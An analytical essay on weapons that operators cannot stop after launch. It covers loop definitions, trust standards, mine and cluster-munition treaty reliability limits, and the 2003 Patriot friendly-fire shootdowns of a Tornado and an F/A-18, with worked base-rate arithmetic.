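# Weapons their operators cannot stop: when they could be justified and what standard of trust they should meet

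## When an operator cannot intervene, and what trust would mean

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) builds the Harpy, a loitering munition (a cross between a drone and a missile), to destroy air-defence radars. A crew launches it from a canister on land or on a ship. It flies over enemy territory, searches for radar emissions, and dives on the source when it detects them. The crew does not need to know beforehand where the radar is, which IAI advertises as an advantage. IAI's sales brochure *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent" and lists "fire and forget" among its highlights.

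After launching a Harpy, the crew cannot call it back, even if a ceasefire begins or a bus full of civilians stops beside the antenna. Its search can last 2.5 hours and cover more than 300 miles, according to Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which also cites the analyst Paul Scharre's description of such munitions as weapons whose attacks no human can intervene in. IAI also makes the Harop, which carries a camera and can stay up for nine hours. According to IAI's *HAROP Long Range Loitering Munition* (2025), a remote operator supervises the Harop and can abort its attack.

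An out-of-the-loop weapon, in the strict sense, is one that its operator cannot stop or redirect between activation and effect. Buried mines are an old example. Sensors and software have expanded the range of targets such weapons can search for and attack, which has increased disagreement over when their use could be justified and how reliable they would have to be.

### The loop and the American definition

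Military writers usually sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon does not attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack on its own while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no person involved.

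The terms are loosely defined. *Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry, treats "semi-autonomous" as another name for on the loop, whereas Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) matches it to in the loop. The encyclopedia entry also discusses a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in its area. A commander can switch the gun off, but the entry still classes it as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets on its own. The entry concedes that the difference from on-the-loop weapons is one of degree.

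The most widely cited definition, which does not use the idea of a loop, comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". If a weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, the directive classes it as semi-autonomous. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a general class of target, so the Harpy, which attacks whatever enemy radar it finds, counts as autonomous.

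This definition classifies a weapon by what it requires from its operator, regardless of whether the operator can stop it. It includes both "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override, and weapons with no override. A fire-and-forget missile may count as semi-autonomous because a pilot picked its target, even if the pilot cannot recall it. Weapons that operators cannot stop can therefore be classed as either autonomous or semi-autonomous.

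Being unable to intervene also differs from deciding not to. IAI offers the Mini Harpy, a smaller munition, with an abort function and a choice between "man in the loop" and fully autonomous operation. A unit that flies it in autonomous mode has given up a decision it could have kept. As Just Security reports, Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target. With either weapon, a commander who loses confidence in the machine can order people to take a larger part. No order given after launch can affect a Harpy, so any safeguard against a wrong attack has to be in place beforehand.

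### Four causes

A stop button is not enough to put a weapon on the "can intervene" side. The Department of Defense requires that the operator of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and this amounts to a test of time. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the weapon, and get a command to it:

time to notice + time to decide + time to send the command < time left before impact

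Four conditions commonly break this inequality, and they do so in different places.

Faster attacks leave an operator less time to intervene. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. A person normally controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode, which engages them faster than any human could. The operator remains present and can in principle switch this mode off, which may prevent the next burst of fire but is unlikely to stop a mistaken one already under way.

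An operator cannot send a command to a weapon whose radio link is lost or jammed. AeroVironment's Red Dragon attack drone has a link through which an operator can redirect it or respond when it reports a target, according to The War Zone's *Red Dragon Highly-Autonomous One-Way Attack Drone Unveiled*, though the company designed it for limited contact. Jamming could thus take away an operator's ability to stop a weapon mid-flight, without any change to the weapon itself. The Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025, reportedly needs no operator to find, select and attack targets, and Ukrainian intelligence has described it as able to operate where radio control fails.

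When a weapon waits unattended, no operator is there to notice a problem. Brookings compares the loitering munition to an airborne mine, because both are explosives that are placed in an environment and respond to whatever their sensors detect. The information a person relied on when activating the weapon also gets older during the wait. The HARM, an anti-radar missile, detonates about 4.5 minutes after launch and has a range of about 55 miles. The Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks the same kind of radar, can search for more than thirty times as long, and a mine can wait for years.

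The remaining cause is a shortage of attention. Anduril describes its products as teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator". Suppose that a person needs fifteen seconds to judge a target and that twenty drones each find one within the same minute. The operator can examine only four in that time. Even if every link works and every drone would obey, the other sixteen attacks must either wait or go ahead unexamined. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, see the growing number of robots per soldier as a reason to change the ideal itself. They argue that "meaningful human control", a popular phrase in the international debate, assumes micromanagement, and that people should instead command machines as they command subordinates, by setting intent, limits and acceptable risk.

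Militaries control some of these conditions more than others. The attacker sets the speed of an incoming missile, but a force decides its own ratio of drones to operators when it buys drones and trains people. A commander who argues that intervention was impossible has a weaker case if the reason is that the same force had too few operators because it wanted to save on staff.

### Where someone draws the loop

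Several American writers would stop using the loop vocabulary, partly because it misleads even people who should know the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements, who said in 2021 that policy did not allow a human out of the loop, although no such rule existed.

The deeper objection is that whether a human is in the loop depends on where the loop's boundaries are drawn. Joseph Chapa, a US Air Force officer who had been his service's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, made this point in the magazine Providence using the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile from 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft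 and calculates an intercept. The human is in the loop if it includes the decision to fire, but not if it includes only that last phase.

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, argues that people are always in control of a weapon because they design it, give it a mission, and decide when and where to use it. Deveraux proposes to redefine the loop as the whole set of considerations about design and use, so that no weapon could count as outside human control. Horowitz makes a similar argument about a hypothetical future missile that uses computer vision to find its target where communications fail. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but the commander who authorised the use of force and the operator who fired it both remain answerable.

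This argument is persuasive about responsibility. A machine cannot take the blame, and the people who chose the mission should not be able to pass it on. But the argument is too broad as an account of control, because it would also count a mine that kills a farmer twenty years after the war as under human control. People do decide the mission, place and time, but they do so before launch, and those decisions leave no way to correct an error that appears afterwards. Just Security describes how such an error could arise. A brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of enemy tanks twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation that the commander approved as a target has scattered to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may go on to search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

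Defenders of autonomy can rightly point out that an artillery shell cannot be recalled either, so being unable to correct a weapon after launch cannot be wrong in itself. But a shell lands within a minute or two on a place that someone chose. Being unable to correct a weapon matters more the longer it is active, the wider it roams, and the more it has to work out for itself about what it is attacking.

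### The rules that apply to every attack

The law of war applies to these weapons as it does to rifles. Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom Deveraux quotes, points out that a weapon could reliably tell soldiers from civilians and still fail to separate legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. The law also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to continue.

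Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. It may be lawful to attack a radar in a field but unlawful to attack the same radar on the roof of an apartment block. A seeker that detects radio emissions can't detect the civilians in the building, so with a weapon like the Harpy, a person has to judge proportionality before launch for every place where the weapon might find a radar.

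The rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that spare civilians. They also require an attack to be cancelled if it turns out to be unlawful, a duty that is hard to meet when the weapon cannot receive a command to stop.

Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state to review a new weapon before adopting it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 includes a legal review in its approval procedure. Such a review covers a weapon and its expected uses, so it cannot settle whether a particular attack is lawful.

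### Three kinds of trust standard

None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate. Judging whether a weapon is good enough to use when its operator cannot intervene requires a trust standard that states how well the weapon must perform and what evidence is needed to show it.

Under an absolute standard, a weapon passes if its false engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects it should not have attacked, stay below a fixed rate. The Department of Defense reasons partly in this way when it asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, although its directive gives no number. Even a rate of one false engagement per thousand launches would mean an expected five wrong attacks in a campaign of five thousand launches. The rate would also need a suitable unit. A rate per launch is of little use for a weapon that lies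 in wait, and a rate per day or month of waiting would be more informative.

A comparative standard measures the machine against the error rate of people who do the same task under the same conditions. The idea has had appeal since at least 2005, when Gordon Johnson of the US Joint Forces Command, quoted in *Warfare*, asked whether robots would do a better job than humans and answered yes. The comparison guards against demanding perfection from machines while tolerating many errors from soldiers. But it puts no ceiling on harm, because if the human record is poor, a machine can improve on it and still kill many civilians. The standard is also hard to apply when intervention is impossible. If twenty missiles approach a ship faster than a crew can respond, there may be no human performance to measure, and the realistic alternative to the automatic gun is a weaker defence or none.

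Expected harm is roughly the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it causes. Absolute and comparative standards usually address the chance of error, whereas containment limits the damage by restricting where the weapon may operate, for how long, and against what type of target. Deveraux cites an American working paper from 2018 that described a hypothetical autonomous weapon able to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex. If everything within the boundary is a military objective, mistaking one building for another wastes little more than ammunition. In 2023 a United Nations expert group likewise called for limits on target types and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation.

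However, the weapon must stay inside the boundary, and the area must contain what the commander believes it contains. Jamming can disturb the weapon's navigation, and civilians may enter the area after launch. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must either end the engagement or ask an operator for further input. A weapon without a link can only end the engagement, which Deveraux reads as destroying itself or returning to base. Strict limits also make the weapons less useful. For that reason, Deveraux rejects a rule permitting attacks only on easily recognised equipment, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, while acknowledging that it could meet the most pressing international concerns.

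## Mines and sensor-fuzed munitions: reliability limits written into treaties

In 1907, delegates to a peace conference in The Hague wrote rules for automatic contact mines, which explode when a ship's hull touches them and could not be called back once laid. The delegates conceded in the preamble to their treaty, Hague Convention VIII, that they could not yet ban these mines, so they restricted their use to give peaceful shipping some protection.

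In the US State Department's published text, Article I forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. It also forbids anchored mines that stay live after breaking loose and torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

In each case the weapon has to become harmless at about the time when its users can no longer predict well what it will hit. A crew that sets a mine adrift can estimate where it will be in an hour but not where it will be next week. An anchored mine stays where its users chose to put it only until the cable snaps. A torpedo that has passed its target is heading for whatever lies beyond. No operator could intervene at that point, so the delegates required a mechanism inside the weapon to make it harmless.

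The convention is much less strict about anchored mines. A belligerent must take "every possible precaution" for peaceful shipping and do its utmost to make the mines harmless within a limited but unspecified time. If it stops watching them, it must announce the danger zones, but only as soon as military needs permit. States that did not yet own mines of the required kind only had to convert their stock as soon as possible.

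The convention also applies only if every belligerent in a war is a party to it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty's history, the convention has therefore never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it influenced the customary law on sea mines.

### Self-destruction and self-deactivation

The Hague rules contain a time limit but no limit on failure rates. States set limits on failure rates for land mines in *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The protocol's strictest technical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft, rockets or artillery scatter from a distance. A force that scatters mines this way knows only roughly where each one landed, and may never reach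 the area to fence or clear it.

The limits rely on two mechanisms. In self-destruction, a device in or on the mine destroys it automatically, typically when a timer runs out. In self-deactivation, the mine stops working because a part it needs, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. Self-deactivation is a useful backup because a battery runs down even if the timer jams.

The protocol's technical annex allows no more than 10 percent of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. With the backup included, no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. If an air force scatters 10,000 mines and all of them activate, up to 1,000 may remain on day 30 and up to 10 may still work on day 120.

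The backup therefore has to disable at least 99 percent of the mines that the first mechanism missed, since 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001. Testing the two mechanisms separately and multiplying their failure rates could not establish this, because a hard landing or a manufacturing fault might damage both at once. The backup would then do worse on the mines that need it. The annex addresses this by setting the limit for the two mechanisms combined.

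One way to measure how much danger the limits remove is to count mine-days, the number of live mines multiplied by the days they stay live. The table gives mine-days for the worst performance the annex allows, assuming the last ten mines stay live for another twenty years.

| Period | Live mines, at most | Mine-days |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Day 30 to day 120 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
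| The next 20 years | 10 | 73,000 |

The total is 463,000 mine-days. The same 10,000 mines without either mechanism would produce about 73 million over twenty years, so the limits remove more than 99 percent of the exposure. Almost two thirds of the remaining exposure falls in the first month, when the annex allows every mine to be live.

The mine-day count also leaves out deactivated mines, which still contain explosive. On day 120, up to 990 of them may lie among the ten live ones. A farmer cannot tell the two kinds apart, so someone has to clear all of them.

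These numbers do not apply to many mines. Soldiers may lay anti-personnel mines without either mechanism inside a marked and fenced area if military personnel monitor it and clear the mines before leaving. These precautions take the place of a timer, but the protocol excuses a force from them if enemy action drives it out of the area, so the safeguard can lapse just when nobody is left to watch the mines. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol requires self-destruction or a similar mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and sets no percentage or number of days. The mine should stop working when it no longer serves its military purpose, so the force that laid it largely decides how long it stays active.

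### The exemption in the cluster munitions ban

The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), held in Dublin, took another approach. A cluster munition opens in the air and releases smaller explosives, called submunitions. Older types scatter dozens or hundreds of them, and those that fail to explode lie on the ground much like mines. The convention bans cluster munitions, but its definition leaves out a munition that has all of these features:

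- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?*, a munition that meets only four of the five conditions is still a cluster munition. The exemption's stated purpose is to avoid "indiscriminate area effects" and the risks from unexploded submunitions, but the text sets no failure rate. The cap on numbers partly makes up for this, because a shell with at most nine submunitions can leave at most nine duds.

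The munitions that fit this description are mostly sensor-fuzed weapons for use against armoured vehicles, such as the German SMArt 155 and the Swedish-French BONUS. Both are artillery shells that eject two submunitions above the target area. Each submunition spins at a tilt as it falls, so its sensors scan a narrowing spiral on the ground. Infrared sensors measure heat, which can reveal an engine against cooler soil, and a radar or laser sensor helps pick out a vehicle's shape or metal. Onboard electronics compare these readings with stored criteria. If they match, the submunition detonates in the air and drives a metal slug through the vehicle's roof. If nothing has matched by the end of the descent, the submunition is supposed to destroy itself.

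The gun crew chooses the area, and the submunition selects a vehicle within it. Nobody can stop the submunition on its way down, but it searches a small area for less than a minute.

### Promised and observed failure rates

The percentages in Amended Protocol II are design standards, requiring that mines be "designed and constructed so that" no more than the permitted share fails. The annex doesn't prescribe a test, a number of trials or a check on how the mines perform in war, although demonstrating a failure rate as low as one in a thousand takes a great many trials. The percentages also apply only to activated mines, so they exclude any mine that lands badly and never arms, even though someone will have to remove it.

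Munitions can fail much more often in war than their buyers expect. The manufacturer and users of the Israeli M85, a cluster submunition with a self-destruct fuze, had put its failure rate at around 1 percent or lower. Israel fired many M85s into southern Lebanon in 2006, and *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) concluded from evidence on the ground that about 10 percent had failed.

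Such gaps arise partly because tests tend to take place on firm, open ground, while bomblets in war fall through trees or land in soft soil. Machine learning engineers call this kind of difference between testing and use a distribution shift. The M85 figure does not carry over directly to mines, because a bomblet should explode on impact and a mine should wait. But if an error of the same size meant that the true rate on day 120 was one in a hundred rather than one in a thousand, the field of 10,000 mines would still contain 100 live ones instead of 10.

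Amended Protocol II requires a force that scatters mines to record their number and type, when it laid them, and how long they should take to self-destruct. The force must also use these records to protect civilians after the fighting ends. A clearance team that has them can divide the number of mines it finds by the number laid and compare the result with the treaty's limit on failures. Few proposals for judging autonomous weapons include even a duty to record how many were launched, where and for how long.

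### Nothing about the right target

These limits all concern how long a weapon stays dangerous or how many explosives it leaves behind, and none sets a maximum for false engagements. A minefield could meet every number in the technical annex and still kill only civilians during its first month.

A pressure-fuzed mine cannot tell soldiers from civilians, so its rate of false engagements depends on who steps on it. Suppose 40 soldiers and 10 civilians step on mines in a field during a battle, so that one in five victims is a civilian. Two months later, the armies have moved on and the villagers have come home, and every victim is a civilian even though the mines have not changed. A time limit helps because it removes the mines before civilians make up a larger share of the people around them. It is a crude substitute for the ability to recognise a target.

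Large numbers of civilians in Syria returned home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Casualties there from mines and leftover explosives rose by more than 50 percent in 2025, to 1,602, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted 6,929 casualties worldwide that year, about 84 percent of them civilians. These totals include casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, so they do not measure how mines with working timers perform.

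Other provisions of Amended Protocol II address targets by applying the ordinary rules of distinction and proportionality to the people who lay the mines. When taking precautions, they must consider how the minefield will affect local people for as long as it exists, and they must give effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it.

The cluster munitions exemption goes a little further, since it requires a submunition that can detect a target. But "a single target object" specifies only how many things the submunition attacks, so one that reliably picked out a bus would meet this requirement. Attacking the bus would still be illegal under the general law of war, but the manufacturer can provide all five required features without showing how often the sensor confuses a bus with an armoured vehicle.

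The risk from such confusion grows with the area the weapon searches. Suppose a sensor mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a tank, and its errors are independent. A submunition that passes over two civilian vehicles has about a 0.2 percent chance of at least one such error. A loitering munition that uses the same sensor and examines 500 civilian vehicles before finding a tank has about a 39 percent chance (1 − 0.999^500).

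The US military faced this problem with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small weapon that could fly around searching for targets. Deveraux quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who writes that the developers tested it successfully but the Department of Defense never fielded it. The department's leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially for larger search areas or longer missions. They were judging whether they could trust the weapon to select targets, which the mine treaties don't address. Work's account doesn't include an error rate that would have been acceptable.

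### The landmine ban and the states leaving it

In the 1990s, many governments concluded that anti-personnel mines should be banned rather than held to reliability limits. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997, or Ottawa Treaty, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer them under any circumstances. The ban applies even to a mine that self-destructs 99.9 percent of the time. It does not cover anti-vehicle mines (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025). The United States, Russia and China never joined, but members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

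Five members on or near Russia's border have left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is at war by then. Poland's was the last of the five to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Lebanon joined in the meantime, and the treaty now has 162 members.

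The wartime exception was meant to stop a state from leaving the treaty when it most wants the weapon. Ukraine, which is at war and so cannot withdraw, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other members rejected this at their meeting that December because the treaty has no provision for suspension. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, found that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines, while Russia has used them widely.

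New production is likely to follow. The Finnish Defence Forces want to buy a million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). In October 2026 the forces were still gauging companies' interest. Finland and Poland together plan for millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

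All five states remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so its 1996 limits matter to them again. The limits will not necessarily lead them to use mines that switch themselves off, because the protocol does not require timers in a border minefield that soldiers lay by hand, fence and guard. But the guards are the people most likely to have to retreat in an invasion, which would leave the mines unguarded.

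The United States has moved in the same direction but kept the idea of a time limit. Abramson reports that in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, with no geographic restriction. The arithmetic above partly supports this policy, because a mine that reliably stops working within four months does far less harm than one that lasts for decades. But the time limit does less to protect people who live near the minefield in the first month, and its benefit depends on mines performing in the field as they did in tests.

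### Torpedo mines

Sea mines have gone further than land mines in selecting targets, and the treaties contain fewer rules about them. The US Navy's Cold War Mark 60 CAPTOR (encapsulated torpedo) was a mine that waited on the seabed with a torpedo inside. Aircraft, ships or submarines could lay it. According to Deveraux, it detected submarines with passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, and launched its torpedo when it acquired one. It did not respond to surface ships. The Navy intended it to keep Soviet submarines from passing between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

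Writers disagree about whether to call such a mine autonomous. Work calls it autonomous because, once in place, it could detect, classify and attack a target with no further human involvement. Scharre hesitates to put mines in the same class as autonomous weapons, since they cannot move around to look for targets and have few ways of "deciding" whether to fire. The distinction makes little difference to a submarine crew, because nobody could be expected to intervene between the sonar detecting their boat and the launch.

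CAPTOR did not attack surface ships, so it excluded nearly all civilian traffic. No pressure-fuzed land mine can exclude civilians this way. Telling an enemy submarine from a friendly or neutral one is harder, and a navy would have to manage part of that risk by keeping its own submarines away and laying the mines in waters that others had little reason to enter.

The older rules barely apply to CAPTOR. Hague Convention VIII covers mines that explode on contact, whereas CAPTOR reacted to sound, and Amended Protocol II excludes anti-ship mines at sea. The Hague rule that a torpedo must become harmless after a miss would, as worded, apply to CAPTOR's torpedo once launched, but neither treaty sets a numerical limit on how long the mine may wait or how often it may choose the wrong target. The US Navy has since worked on a successor called Hammerhead, which also holds a torpedo until a submarine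 comes within reach.

Deveraux proposes a similar weapon for the air, a "minefield" of loitering munitions that patrol within set boundaries and attack set types of target. Operators could switch it off to let neutral traffic through and remove it afterwards without leaving explosives in the ground. But if an enemy jams the link, operators can no longer switch it off, and it stays dangerous until something inside it runs out, much as in the arrangement of 1907.

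## The Patriot missile battery in 2003: engagements too fast for useful intervention

Nobody can stop a buried mine because nobody is there when it goes off. A missile-defence crew is at the controls throughout an attack but may have too little time to intervene effectively.

Phalanx, a US Navy ship gun, is an extreme example. If an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres per second and the gun can hit it from 1.5 kilometres away, the missile covers that distance in five seconds. A sailor who spent three seconds checking a display would leave the gun two seconds to fire. This is why the gun has an automatic mode. The sailor makes the main decision earlier, which is whether to switch that mode on with particular ships and aircraft nearby.

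The US Army's Patriot has a much longer range, but its targets can be faster. A ballistic missile descending at 1.5 kilometres per second covers 45 kilometres in half a minute. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort an interceptor in flight, so Patriot is not strictly an out-of-the-loop weapon. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots with crews at the controls shot down two friendly aircraft.

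In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces part of the problem to the origin of its automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that the mode's control logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are much more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed that guidance after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army came to trust it. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, so he has some stake in having been right, but the official inquiries support much of his account.

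### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing both crew members instantly.

The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics. The descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

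Another check should have caught the error. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, a ground unit sends a radio query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder sends no reply, just like a missile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know they needed it.

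The battery could send encrypted queries, known as Mode 4, but it had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. It is unclear how much they would have helped, since a complete power failure would presumably have disabled both modes.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the launch.

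A minute is a long time compared with a Phalanx engagement. The board thought that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms.

The crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its own link to headquarters. If the crew had known more about the airspace, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

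US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. It concluded that the transponder's failure had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its investigators found no negligence by the crew. The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it listed the rules themselves among eight contributory factors. The rules were a poor safeguard because an attentive crew could follow them and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

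### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units put their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the control system in automatic mode.

On 2 April, US Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's findings. A Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which also classified its track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the front made the same mistake and judged that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, and White was killed.

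Hawley writes instead that the officer in charge at the battalion said to bring the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. Both versions may be partly right, since an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* also reports that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not explain how.

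Hawley also thinks the crew never knew they were shooting at an aircraft. In his account, radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, but there was no missile there, and it homed in on the nearby F/A-18. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft.

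If interference between the radars was the cause, the two batteries did not provide independent evidence. Suppose each radar shows a false missile once in a thousand opportunities. Both would show one at the same time only once in a million if their errors were independent, but the chance could be close to one in a thousand if the same interference affected both. A crew that treated the second report as independent confirmation could therefore overestimate the strength of its evidence by a factor of up to a thousand.

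### Trusting the software

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their assigned areas, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. None of the nine caused damage or deaths.

The Board was much more critical of how Patriots dealt with friendly aircraft. Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for the war in Iraq,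 and it recommended more operator involvement and control.

Psychologists call it automation bias when people accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The Tornado's loss is often cited as an example, and Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". But the crew had one minute to respond to a warning that their lives were in danger, and they had been trained to believe it, so it would be unfair to treat this as their personal failing.

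Telling operators to be more alert would not have solved the problem either. The general in charge of Army air defence training described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and when they have to step in, they need time to understand the situation. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016), from the United Nations research institute UNIDIR, argues for similar reasons that pairing people with machines will not by itself prevent accidents. Trusting the machine less does not guarantee a better result. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct altitude data and shot down an Iranian airliner.

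Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference in 2003, because the faulty identification left them little time or information with which to overrule the computer. The British finding about delay suggests that the operators could have done something useful in the Tornado case, but only if their training had allowed them to wait. A link to headquarters would have given them better grounds for waiting. Without that training or a link, the button that stopped a launch was of little use.

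### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile that Patriots engaged. When friendly flights outnumber missiles by so much, a large share of even a very accurate system's alerts can be false.

Suppose there are 41,000 friendly flights and 10 hostile missiles, that the system detects every missile, and that it raises a false alarm on a fixed share of friendly flights. The table shows what the crews would see.

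| False alarm rate per friendly flight | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 10 | 29% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 10 | 4% |

A system that correctly identified 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft would still be wrong in four out of five of its alerts. For only 1 percent of its alerts to be false, it could raise a false alarm on only about one flight in 400,000.

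In a heavier attack, a larger share of the same software's alerts would be correct. With 1,000 hostile missiles and a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, there would still be 41 false alerts, but they would be only 4 percent of the total. Training crews to trust the system could therefore make sense for a war with the Soviet Union and be dangerous in Iraq, even if the error rate were the same in both.

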